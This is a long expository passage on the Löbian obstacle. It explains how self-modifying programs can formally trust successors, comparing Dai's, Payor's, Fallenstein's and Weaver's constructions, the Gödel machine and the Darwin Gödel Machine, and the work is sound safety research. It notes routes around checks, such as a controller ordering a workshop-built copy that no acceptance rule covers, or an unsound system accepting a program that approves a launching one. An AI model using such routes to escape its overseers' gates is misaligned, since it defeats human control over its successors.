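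Nobody would want to build that controller, but the loss also affects ordinary mathematics. One example is a sequence that starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts one. The next step writes the result in powers of 3, changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts one, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it climbs to a number with more than 100 million digits before it comes back down.

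Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't prove the statement for all starting numbers at once. PA(1) can, if its extra axioms include formulas with variables. It proves that PA(0) has a proof for every starting number, then uses those axioms to conclude that every sequence reaches 0.

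Suppose a proposed controller works through the sequence starting from *n* before it answers request number *n*. Given enough time and memory, it answers every request. A gate that uses PA(1) could verify this, but one that uses PA(0) could not.

Engineers who plan for a billion changes could start higher up the tower, at PA(1,000,000,000), and every successor would still have at least the whole of Peano arithmetic. But they have to fix the number of changes in advance, and correcting a typo uses up a level just as a complete redesign does. Each change also makes the controller less able to assess replacements, even though the program is supposed to be improving itself.

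An infinite starting level doesn't remove the limit. Let PA(ω) be the system that contains the axioms of PA(*n*) for every whole number *n*. A controller that uses PA(ω) can accept a successor that uses PA(1,000) or PA(1,000,000), but not one that uses PA(ω). If it accepts a successor at level 1,000, the chain can go down at most 1,000 more levels. Logicians have defined levels beyond ω, but every descending sequence of them also ends after finitely many steps.

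### How this differs from undecidability

Rice's theorem implies that any gate that never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. This matters little if designers can choose programs that are easy to reason about. But the Löbian obstacle affects even programs chosen for that reason. D, for example, has a simple plan, and an engineer can prove it safe in a few lines.

AI(7) can't find a proof that AI(7) is safe, even though PA(8) has a short one. The obstacle is one assumption that PA(8) has and PA(7) lacks, not the length of the proof or the difficulty of finding it. Adding that assumption to PA(7) produces a new system that lacks the same assumption about itself. Fallenstein insisted on this distinction in 2013, saying that research on the obstacle had never been an attempt to get around undecidability.

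The obstacle also arises only if the program can replace its own checking code, which a read-only installer prevents. A commenter on *seeking collaborators* would prefer research on similar designs, in which the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" but the AI it produces can still become very powerful. The commenter thought such designs might make desirable properties easier to prove, but still considered the Löbian obstacle important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

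### Steinhardt's objection

Steinhardt thought MIRI was wrong to start from Löb's theorem. In a 2013 debate under the post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, he pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without running into any such obstacle. Researchers in program analysis also prove facts about programs every day.

He accepted that "my successor is safe because it does only what it proves safe" doesn't work as a proof, but he saw no reason to develop a new branch of logic to make it work. He would instead prove the successor safe by examining what its code does, for instance by sorting its states into finitely many classes. He also suggested requiring every proposed modification to come with a proof that it is safe.

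Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work began with this last suggestion, which is the design of controller C. To believe that the design is safe, Steinhardt had to infer that a modification is safe from a proof that it is safe. That inference relies on line 3, which he doubted the program would ever need.

Fallenstein's reply is correct if a modification can replace the code that checks proofs. But Steinhardt's example was a program that replaces the routine for choosing actions. If the checking code is outside that routine and never changes, the program is a version of the read-only installer, and the obstacle doesn't arise.

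Her main argument concerned later generations. Suppose program 1 builds program 2, and so on up to program 1,000,000. The last program may rest on design principles that nobody understood at the start, and program 999,999 may be far more intelligent than the people who wrote program 1. Those people can't analyse the last program's loops and variables in advance. They have to argue that it is safe because program 999,999 accepts only safe programs, which is true because program 999,998 accepts only safe programs, and so on back to program 1. Program 1 isn't very intelligent either, so it has to reason the same way about program 2.

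### Trusting a successor without predicting it

This argument relies on what MIRI calls the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a program that could predict the actions of its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are. A program therefore has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms.

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe its moves would tend to win, even though they didn't know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply.

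A comment on Fallenstein's game states the principle as a rule about logic: a proof may mention a successor's actions and sensor readings only in general statements. A proof may therefore include "For every request, the output is not the launch signal", but not "On request 1 the output is 'report 20', on request 2 it is 'report 21'".

The comment justifies the rule by counting cases. A program that checks its successor case by case must consider every combination of sensor reading, action and state of the world. If it can check a billion billion cases, or about 2^60, then the successor's sensors, actions and surroundings must together take no more than about 60 bits to describe. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a successor that can be checked this way has to be much smaller than the program that checks it.

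The Löbian obstacle appears when our general reason for trusting a successor is that it acts only on what its own formal system proves, and that system is at least as strong as the one we are using. The principle alone doesn't lead to the obstacle, since an ordinary formal system can prove that the counter stays even without predicting any of its moves.

Fallenstein showed that a proof covering a million generations can't work through the details of each program. That doesn't mean the proof must rely on each program reasoning correctly. The proof for the read-only gate covers any number of generations without depending on the details of later programs or on how well they reason.

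The gate is possible, though, because a launch is one signal on one wire. Fallenstein had in mind a program that acts in the world and finds new ways to achieve its goals with whatever materials it discovers. It is hard to see where engineers could put a fixed check on such a program, or how the check would recognise a bad action. If the only protection is the successor's own judgement, its predecessor has to decide whether to trust that judgement, and the obstacle applies to any predecessor that must decide by formal proof.

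### Does the predecessor have to use proofs?

In response to Steinhardt's example of human beings, Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but doubted that a system relying on it could make billions of changes to itself safely. She asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that repeatedly modifies itself while trying to preserve its values. She expected the emulation to fail, either by ending up with very different values or by ceasing to work, unless it realised how much confidence each change required. In that case, she expected it to stop well short of a billion changes, because ordinary reasoning couldn't provide that confidence.

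Steinhardt thought there was probably some form of reasoning close enough to human reasoning to avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, yet safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Neither he nor Fallenstein could support their expectation with a worked example. Steinhardt complained that MIRI had produced no concrete case of the obstacle, and that every case he knew from his own work in AI and verification was evidence against it. Fallenstein could describe simple logical agents that run into the obstacle, but not a realistic AI, because nobody at the time could write down a general AI that worked in the real world.

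A third participant in the debate took a middle position, arguing that the success of human reasoning may be a sign that a solution exists, but that no known formal framework could express the thought that "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

Fallenstein didn't expect a real AI to prove that its actions would have good outcomes. In the MIRI interview, she calls proof a toy model and says any practical AI will have to use probabilities. One of her two reasons for studying proofs anyway is that Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, including Turing's proof about the halting problem, and similar arguments also limit simple forms of probabilistic reasoning. She thought the problem was unlikely to disappear once probabilities replaced proofs.

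Later work gives some support to the opposite view. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

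Her other reason is that most of the program's changes require extreme confidence, which testing can't provide. An early change must keep working after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate those conditions in advance. She considered formally checked proofs the only known way to be confident enough about conditions so different from those engineers can test.

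She expected future AIs to prove theorems about all their own components, which surprised the interviewer because formal verification took so much human labour. She replied that AIs wouldn't tire of the work, and that engineers could build them so that their intuitions about code were easy to turn into proofs. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries suggest that she was right about the labour. But those proofs analyse what particular code does, as Steinhardt recommended, and verifying a library that reads text files doesn't require working out whether a program can trust its own replacement.

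## Which constructions let a program trust its successors?

Several constructions let a program accept successors that evaluate replacements exactly as it does. Löb's theorem prevents the program from proving these successors safe, so it proves something weaker. Designers who trust the formal system can conclude from this weaker result that every chain of successors is safe.

We can compare the constructions by changing only the launch controller's rule for accepting replacements. Every version refuses all requests to launch. It replaces itself with a program Y if somebody attaches a valid proof of whatever the rule requires, written in a formal system T (Peano arithmetic unless stated otherwise). We say the controller "accepts Y" if such a proof exists, however long. The direct construction, C, requires a proof that Y is safe, and it rejects a copy of itself.

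### Accepting programs that accept no more

A program can refer to its own source code, a technique called quining after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A controller that uses quining to accept only exact copies of itself would reject a copy with a corrected typo. A more flexible controller could accept any program that T proves equivalent to itself, including a copy with merge sort in place of bubble sort. But it would reject a program that answered a temperature request more accurately.

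Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also works on decision theory, proposed a better rule in the discussion of *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, the post that introduced the self-destruct game. For the launch controller, the rule is:

> Accept Y if T proves that Y never launches and that this controller would accept every program Y would accept.

The controller can accept its own copy because both parts are easy to prove. The copy's code shows that it never launches, and the copy would obviously accept every program that the original would accept.

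If T is sound, Dai's controller is safe. Suppose it accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. Then Y never launches, and the controller would also have accepted Z, so Z never launches either. The same reasoning applies to every later program in the chain. T never has to prove that its own theorems are true, because the rule compares Y's decisions with the controller's instead of requiring a proof that those decisions are safe.

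Löb's theorem even helps this controller accept more programs. Suppose a program called Copier never launches and accepts only exact copies of itself. Dai's controller accepts Copier if T proves that the controller would accept everything Copier accepts. Since Copier accepts only itself, the controller accepts Copier if T proves "the controller accepts Copier". T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the controller accepts Copier, and the controller therefore accepts it.

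The rule excludes any successor that would accept something the controller would not. Fallenstein thought this was rather limiting for a program meant to build something better than itself. A successor can get better at measuring temperatures, but it can't accept safe programs that its predecessor would have rejected. For example, a controller that uses Peano arithmetic rejects one that uses PA(1), which adds the axiom that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

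Dai's original program had an adjustable level in the tower PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on. He expected the version at level 3 to accept one at level 4, or at an astronomically higher level. Another participant asked what the levels added, and Dai agreed that they might give only an illusion of self-improvement, because no version can go beyond PA(ω), the system that contains every level.

### Building a copy instead of becoming one

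Yudkowsky replied that he and Marcello Herreshoff had already considered quining. Every version they tried treated decisions about modifying the program differently from decisions about acting in the world.

Suppose the launch controller can also order a workshop to build a second controller from transistors and connect it to the launch wire. Dai's rule covers only programs offered as replacements, so to approve this order the controller would have to prove that the consequences are safe. It can't prove that about a machine that judges replacements the same way it does. It would therefore reject a copy built on a workbench even though it would accept the same copy in its own memory. Yudkowsky called this an arbitrary boundary between processes inside and outside the program, with different levels of mathematical trust on each side, but he still thought quining was worth exploring.

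Dai suggested that updateless decision theory, a theory of choice he had developed, might remove the boundary. A program using it considers possible tables that assign an output to every input, rather than choosing one action at a time. It works out what would happen if it and all its copies followed each table. A copy on a workbench follows the same table, so the program doesn't need a separate proof that the copy will behave well. However, this covers only copies of the program and programs provably equivalent to it, and Dai conceded that something less "brute force" would eventually be needed.

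Another objection was that a program can approve a successor this way only if it knows exactly what the successor will do, so the successor can't be smarter. One participant answered with a version of the self-destruct game in which each program arrives encrypted, with keys that take longer to compute each round. Later programs have more time, so the first program can't work out what most of its successors will do. But each program can decrypt the next one and look for a proof that the two are equivalent, which can be much easier than predicting what either will do.

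### Requiring a proof that later proofs will exist

James Payor presented another approach in 2025 in *Working through a small tiling result*. On his account, the direct construction fails because it looks for one proof of fixed length that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. He suggests proving instead that whenever a successor is accepted, a proof about that successor will exist. For missiles, his definition is:

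> A program X is good if X never launches and, for every program Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good.

Payor's controller accepts Y if T proves that Y is good.

The definition of "good" uses the word itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves. The technique that produced the self-referential sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem can also produce a formula that refers to itself in this way.

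All solutions to the definition are equivalent. Suppose two properties both satisfy it. They can differ only through what T proves about each of them, so if T proves that they agree, they do agree. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem T proves that they agree. A reader had worried that the definition might have many different solutions, as the circular definition of "safe" did, and that a controller using one would therefore reject a controller using another. The reader withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

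T can now prove that Payor's controller is good:

1. The controller never launches.
2. If it accepts Y, then T proves that Y is good.
3. These are the two conditions in the definition, so the controller is good.

The second line restates the controller's rule. The direct construction needed another line, "if T proves that Y is safe, then Y is safe", which T can't prove for every Y. Payor's definition doesn't need that line because it requires only a proof that Y is safe.

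The engineers still have to show that "good" programs are safe. If the controller accepts Y, then T proves that Y is good. If T is also sound, then Y is good, which means that Y never launches and that T proves each of Y's successors is good. The same argument applies to each successor in turn, so no program in the chain launches.

Consistency isn't enough for this step, although it was enough for the direct construction. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". T is consistent, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so the axiom implies that Peano arithmetic, and therefore T, proves everything. So T proves the false statement "T proves that every program is good".

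A program called Open never launches but accepts every replacement. T proves that Open is good, so Payor's controller accepts Open. Open then accepts Bad, the program that launches on its first request. The direct construction would have rejected Open even with this T. The engineers have to assume more about T to let the controller accept its own copy.

Payor's controller accepts every program that the direct construction accepts, as well as the direct construction itself. But it rejects some programs that are safe if T is sound. Suppose the proof that a program Y is good is too long to store, and the proposer sends a short proof that the long proof exists. Payor gives the example of a successor that accepts programs on the basis of such short proofs. To accept this successor, his controller needs T to prove, for every Y:

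> If T proves that T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for Bad only if it also proves "T proves that Bad is good". That statement is false, so a sound system doesn't prove it, and the controller rejects the successor.

Payor calls his repair brittle. It works because the successor also searches for a proof before it accepts anything, so one more layer of "T proves" fits into the definition in the right place. He would prefer a general theory that didn't require designing the layers by hand for each problem.

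He also says the idea is at least 13 years old and credits Giles, a commenter on Fallenstein's 2012 post. Giles called a program quasi-safe if it doesn't self-destruct at the start, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that it doesn't self-destruct after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it doesn't self-destruct after two steps, and so on. Fallenstein suspected at the time that this might be equivalent to Dai's approach.

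Payor's rule is the same as the version of Dai's rule given above. Dai's controller accepts Z when T proves that Z meets Dai's condition, so we can replace "this controller would accept Z" in the condition with "T proves that Z meets this condition". Writing "is good" for "meets this condition" then gives Payor's definition. Payor's version makes it easier to see what the engineers must assume, but it doesn't make the controller accept anything new. Yudkowsky's objection about the copy on the workbench also applies to Payor's version.

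### Comparing the number of steps to a launch

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, the 2017 post in which the program must keep accepting chocolate, first tries a simpler rule:

> Accept Y if T proves that if this controller is safe, then Y is safe.

This is easy to prove for an exact copy, because the copy is safe if the controller is. Unfortunately, the rule also accepts every unsafe program. Let P be the statement "the controller accepts Bad". We can show that if T proves P, then P is true:

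1. Suppose T proves that the controller accepts Bad.
2. T also proves that Bad is unsafe, so it proves that the controller is unsafe.
3. T therefore proves "if the controller is safe, then Bad is safe", because it has refuted the first half.
4. This is the proof the controller requires, so it accepts Bad.

This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, T proves P, so by the steps above the controller accepts Bad. A commenter on Fallenstein's post suggested almost the same rule in 2012, with a limit on proof length, but withdrew it after failing to prove that the resulting program was safe.

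The 2017 post repairs the rule by counting steps. A program can launch in one step if it launches on some request, in two if it accepts a program that launches, in three if it accepts a program that accepts one that launches, and so on. The new rule is:

> Accept Y if T proves that, for every *n*, if this controller can't lead to a launch within *n* steps, then neither can Y.

The rule counts handovers rather than computation steps. One reader pointed out that a rule counting computation steps might accept a program that ran the controller to completion and then refused the chocolate, because that program would take longer to fail than the controller.

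The rule excludes Bad because Bad launches in one step, and T can prove that the controller doesn't. Even if the controller accepted Bad, the launch would come in the controller's second step, so the argument that defeated the earlier rule no longer works.

If T is sound, we can prove the controller safe by induction. It can't launch in one step, so neither can any program it accepts. The controller therefore can't lead to a launch within two steps, so no program it accepts can either. That rules out a launch within three steps of the controller, and so on for every number of steps.

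The controller accepts a copy of itself, many modified versions of itself, and every program that T proves safe. The post says it also accepts at least one program that Dai's rule excludes, but leaves the reader to find an example.

One answer adapts the earlier controller that launches only if it finds a contradiction in PA(6). A program called Searcher launches only if it finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, which can't prove that Searcher never launches. Let Holder be a program that never launches and accepts only Searcher. Dai's controller would not accept Searcher, so it rejects Holder. The 2017 controller accepts Holder because T can prove that Holder would lead to a launch no sooner than the controller itself. If Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, so the controller would accept Bad and launch in two steps. Holder would also need two steps.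 If there is no contradiction, Holder never leads to a launch.

### A safety margin of unknown size

Fallenstein's construction also counts steps, but builds the counting into the formal system. Her first attempt, in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, contained an error. The proof used a procedure that inserts a definite number into a formula, but applied it to K − 1, where K had no definite value. A reader found the error, and she published a corrected proof in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012).

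The corrected version adds a symbol K to Peano arithmetic. K stands for a whole number, but no axiom says which one. For every statement C, the system has this extra axiom:

> If K is greater than 0 and this system proves C, then C is true with K − 1 in place of K.

Fallenstein calls the system PPT, for "parametric polymorphism trick". In programming, parametric polymorphism lets the same code work with different types of data, so one function can reverse a list of numbers or a list of words. Similarly, a proof in PPT holds for every value of K.

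She proves by induction that PPT's axioms are true for every value of K. When K is 0, the extra axioms are trivially true because each begins "if K is greater than 0". Now suppose all the axioms are true when K is 6. Then everything PPT proves is also true when K is 6. When K is 7, the extra axioms state only that whatever PPT proves is true with 7 − 1 = 6 in place of K, so they are true as well. The same argument applies from any number to the next.

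According to a commenter, Herreshoff asked whether PPT must be inconsistent. Löb's theorem doesn't show that it is, because PPT proves "if PPT proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" only under the condition that K is greater than 0. PPT can't remove this condition, because its axioms are also true when K is 0. The implication can seem unconditional because "0 = 1" doesn't mention K, so subtracting one from K leaves the statement unchanged.

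Another reader asked what happens if we replace K with 15, which makes the condition true. This gives a stronger system whose axioms still refer to PPT, not to the new system. The new system can prove PPT consistent, just as PA(1) can prove Peano arithmetic consistent.

Fallenstein's controller accepts Y if PPT proves that Y is safe for K steps, meaning that none of the first K programs in any chain starting with Y ever launches. PPT can prove the same about the controller:

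1. The controller never launches.
2. If it accepts Y, then PPT proves that Y is safe for K steps.
3. If K is greater than 0, the extra axiom implies that Y is safe for K − 1 steps.
4. The controller is the first program in the chain, and the next K − 1 don't launch, so the controller is safe for K steps. If K is 0, there is nothing to prove.

The third line loses one step, and the controller's own good behaviour makes up for it in the fourth. The loss never accumulates, because K doesn't stand for a particular number that could fall to zero. From outside the system, we know that a proof in PPT holds for every K, so every program the controller accepts is safe for any number of steps.

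The third line also has to cover all possible programs Y. In a draft introduction to *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, Fallenstein noticed that her axioms covered only one fixed statement at a time, so they couldn't support this step. The finished version therefore also allows statements with a variable, such as "*x* is safe for K steps".

This controller accepts the successor that Payor's wrongly rejects. Suppose the successor accepts Y when PPT proves that PPT proves that Y is safe for K steps. If K is greater than 0, the extra axiom lets PPT remove the first "PPT proves" without lowering K, because here K occurs only inside a quoted statement. Applying the axiom again gives "Y is safe for K − 1 steps", which the fourth line requires.

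The controller also accepts a successor that checks safety proofs in PA(1). If K is 1, only the successor's own behaviour matters. If K is greater than 1, PPT can prove that PA(1) is consistent, which is enough to show that PA(1)'s safety proofs are correct. The same argument fails for PA(2) when K is 2, so the controller rejects a successor that uses PA(2).

Although PPT accepts these successors, it can't prove any more ordinary arithmetic than Peano arithmetic can. Fallenstein observes that the two systems prove exactly the same statements that don't mention K. This holds because replacing K with 0 throughout a PPT proof makes every extra axiom trivial. Like Peano arithmetic, PPT therefore can't prove Goodstein's theorem for all starting numbers. Engineers could start with a sound system stronger than Peano arithmetic, and every successor would keep its full strength, but they would have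 to choose that system in advance and assume that it is sound.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 work on self-modifying agents included this approach and another that uses an endless series of formal systems. Each system has an axiom stating that whatever the next system proves is true. Without a restriction, the series is inconsistent, because any proof in the first system becomes a proof in the second when every index is raised by one, so the first system's axiom would also imply that its own theorems are true.

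System number *n* in the series trusts the next one only if *n* doesn't encode a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every number. Arithmetic can check any particular number but can't prove the condition for all of them at once, so it can't justify raising every index. However, each system in the series proves that ZF is inconsistent, which mathematicians believe is false. A controller using one of these systems would still give correct verdicts on safety as long as the system was consistent, because a finite record can refute any false claim that a program is safe. But it would be strange to give a program axioms that prove ZF inconsistent and expect it to do good mathematics.

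### Having the right to assert a statement

The mathematician Nik Weaver found these constructions clever but unnatural. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), he begins with an agent that may act only after proving a particular statement. Its assistant, which uses the same formal system, reports finding a proof. The agent knows that the assistant never makes mistakes, but it still can't act until it has checked the proof line by line.

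Weaver gives two cases where letting the agent act on a proof that a proof exists doesn't help. In the first, the agent needs the statement "every number has this property". It knows that it could prove the property for each number separately, but it still may not be able to prove the general statement. In the second, the agent proves "either A is true or A is provable". Both possibilities seem to justify the action, but the agent can't establish which one holds.

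Weaver adds a predicate "assertible" to the system, meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. One axiom says that if a statement is true, it is assertible. This fits the intuitionistic logic Weaver uses, where asserting a statement already means having a justification for it. The reverse, "if a statement is assertible, it is true", is not an axiom.

With these axioms, the system can prove that all its theorems and its own consistency are assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system still can't conclude that its theorems are true. To let the agent act, Weaver adds a rule outside the system that if proving A permits an action, proving that A is assertible permits it too. The rule covers both difficult cases. If every instance of a general statement is provable, each instance is assertible, and an axiom then makes the general statement assertible. If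 A is either true or provable, A is assertible in both cases.

The drawback is that the agent can't always assume, as ordinary logic does, that a statement about assertibility is either true or false. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. In ordinary logic, the system could then prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, but intuitionistic logic blocks this step.

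These methods let an agent act on an assistant's theorem, but accepting a successor that acts independently is harder. Suppose a controller accepts programs that it can prove are "assertibly safe". The controller can prove only that it is assertible that an equal successor is assertibly safe. Each further generation adds another layer of assertibility, so a controller has to accept one more layer than its successor does.

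Weaver sets the number of layers with an endless list of constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each greater than the next. The first agent acts if it can prove that the goal is assertible with κ₁ layers, the second with κ₂ layers, and so on. All the agents use the same formal system. Whole numbers can't decrease forever, but the constants introduce no contradiction, because any one proof mentions only finitely many of them, and we can assign ordinary whole numbers to those by making κ₁ large enough. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number", much like Fallenstein's K.

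The agents' designers have to assume that the original system is sound. Weaver proves that no false statement of arithmetic then becomes a theorem, even with any finite number of layers of "assertible" in front of it. Assuming only consistency is again too weak, because Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent but would make 0 = 1 assertible. Weaver assumes without proof that his theorems carry over to the system with the constants.

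He also mentions a simpler solution, letting the second agent find proofs but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The read-only installer is one such design.

### Giving up knowledge of one's own beliefs

One can also avoid Löb's theorem by dropping one of the assumptions in its proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for formal logics of knowledge and belief. These logics usually include positive introspection, which says that if an agent believes a statement, it also believes that it believes it. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the corresponding fact about T, that if T proves a statement, it can also prove that it does.

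Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with a weaker requirement. In one of the two proposed logics, an agent may believe a statement only if it doesn't believe that it doesn't know the statement. In the other, it may believe a statement only if it doesn't know that it doesn't know the statement. In both, an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it, which Ahrenbach considers realistic for people.

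The usual proof of Löb's theorem no longer works in these logics. But in both, it is still assumed that whatever an agent knows is true, and that an agent knows every theorem of the logic. These two assumptions lead to a contradiction if the agent can express self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach requires. Let L be the sentence "the agent doesn't know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know L. This is L itself, so we have proved L, and the agent must know it after all. The philosopher Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach's soundness proof doesn't rule out the contradiction, because it doesn't cover sentences like L.

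The approach also doesn't fit a controller that checks proofs, because any system containing Peano arithmetic has positive introspection. Engineers could remove it only by making the system too weak to reason about its own proof checker. Ahrenbach describes how an agent's beliefs relate to one another, but doesn't give a rule for accepting successors.

### Five proposed replacements for the launch controller

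The table shows which of five proposed replacements each version of the launch controller accepts, assuming that T is Peano arithmetic and that Fallenstein's version adds K to it.

| Proposed replacement | Direct construction | Dai and Payor | 2017 rule | Fallenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that rejects all replacements and provably never launches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An exact copy of the controller | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
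| A version that also accepts a proof that the required proof exists | No | No | No | Yes |
| A controller that checks safety proofs in PA(1) | No | No | No | Yes |
| A controller that checks safety proofs in PA(2) | No | No | No | No |

Weaver's approach doesn't fit the table because each generation uses a different rule. His first controller could accept an equal successor that requires one layer fewer, but it would need the extra constants and the restricted logic.

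Fallenstein's controller is the most permissive of these, but it uses a stronger formal system and fails badly if that system is consistent but unsound. With the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", PPT proves that K is 0, because any larger value would imply that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Every program is safe for 0 steps, so the controller accepts Bad immediately. Dai's, Payor's and the 2017 controllers would still reject Bad if it were offered directly, but would accept Open, which accepts Bad.

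Engineers can avoid this problem by starting with a system they have good reason to consider sound, such as Peano arithmetic. But people would have to approve any new axiom, as with the proof-checking gate, because none of the rules establishes that the axiom is true.

For the launch controller, the read-only installer is simpler than the other constructions and accepts more successors, since it never relies on a successor to check replacements. The other constructions are useful if engineers also want the program to be able to replace its proof checker.

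Even then, Yudkowsky's objection matters if the controller can order a second controller from a workshop and have somebody connect it to the launch wire. The order would be an ordinary output, and none of these rules would apply to the new machine.

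## Can it be proved that the program will keep optimising the same quantity?

Proofs that a program will keep optimising the same quantity exist for some idealised programs, but they have to establish much more than "never launch". They must compare a successor with every alternative, including rejecting it and searching for longer. The known results either depend on a proof search that may never succeed or assume an agent that reasons almost perfectly about its own future.

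### Comparing a successor with the alternatives

Suppose the launch controller's utility function is the missile site's state of repair. Every day it gives the maintenance crew one of two orders, which score as follows:

| Order | Repair points | Electricity points |
|---|---|---|
| Service the pumps | 6 | 1 |
| Shut down the heating | 2 | 9 |

The controller orders the crew to service the pumps. Somebody then offers it a successor whose code differs only in that it adds up electricity points instead of repair points. The successor orders the heating shut down every day. Neither order is the launch signal, so the successor obeys the prohibition, and a gate that checks only for launches will accept it. After 100 days the site has 200 repair points instead of 600.

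Proving that the successor never launches requires examining only the successor, but proving that it serves the old purpose at least as well as its predecessor requires predicting what both programs would do and how the site would respond to each.

A successor that beats the present controller may still not be the best choice. Suppose the present controller earns 6 repair points a day, a successor available today would earn 7, and ten more days of searching would find one that earns 9. Over 100 days, switching now gives 700 points, while waiting gives 10 × 6 + 90 × 9 = 870. Switching now is a mistake unless today's successor would also keep searching and find the better program. So the proof has to account for the changes a successor would later make.

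### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that makes this whole comparison before it changes itself. One part of the program deals with the world, and another searches for proofs. The program can rewrite both parts. Its initial code contains axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- the rewards and costs of inputs, outputs and computation
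- whatever the designers know about how the environment reacts
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of text
- the initial contents of the memory, including the program's own code
- the utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

The search runs many small programs that write proofs. Shorter ones get more time, and every allowance doubles from one round to the next. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying an inference rule or recording something the machine has observed in its own memory. They can also write a proposed rewrite of the machine. The machine runs the rewrite only after one of them has proved this statement about it, for some definite time *t*:

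> The utility of running this rewrite at time *t* is higher than the utility of leaving the program as it is.

Leaving the program as it is means continuing the search and making any better change that the search later finds. In the repair example, the statement is false for the successor that earns 7 points a day, because 700 is less than 870.

Schmidhuber calls a switch that passes this test globally optimal, meaning that switching now is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find something else. A far better program may exist, but the switch still qualifies if the searcher would never find it. The result also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If one of them is the false claim that the pumps never freeze, the machine may prove that shutting down the heating is harmless.

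The utility function is one of the axioms, so the machine uses it to judge every proposed rewrite. The machine can replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. It would reject the electricity saver, because 200 repair points are fewer than 600. The theorem protects the pursuit of the quantity, but the code may change radically. Schmidhuber notes that if the most rewarding behaviour is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

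People often asked him what stops a later change from being destructive. He answers that utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so the proof for the first change has to cover all the changes that follow from it.

This makes the statement hard to prove. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher, because it needs to know only which option is better, not the exact utility of either. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites that the machine proves useful really are useful. The axioms can't establish this in general, so the Löbian obstacle arises here too. A limited lifetime would help only in principle, like the limited search in the self-destruct game. This may be less of a problem for a change that leaves the proof searcher alone, because the same later rewrites can then appear on both sides of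 the comparison.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and that in some environments it will never prove one. His theorem guarantees that any changes the machine makes are good by its own standard, but not that it will make any.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a program that writes code depends on how the underlying language model was trained. Their system still rewrites itself, but it tests changes on benchmarks instead of proving them beneficial.

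Their system starts with one coding agent, which is Python code around a language model that stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

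After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the system hadn't used during the search. With that model, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5%.

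Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. The Gödel machine could in principle accept such a step, because its theorem counts everything that the step makes possible later. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to approximate this with tests, using a measure that applies to an agent's clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

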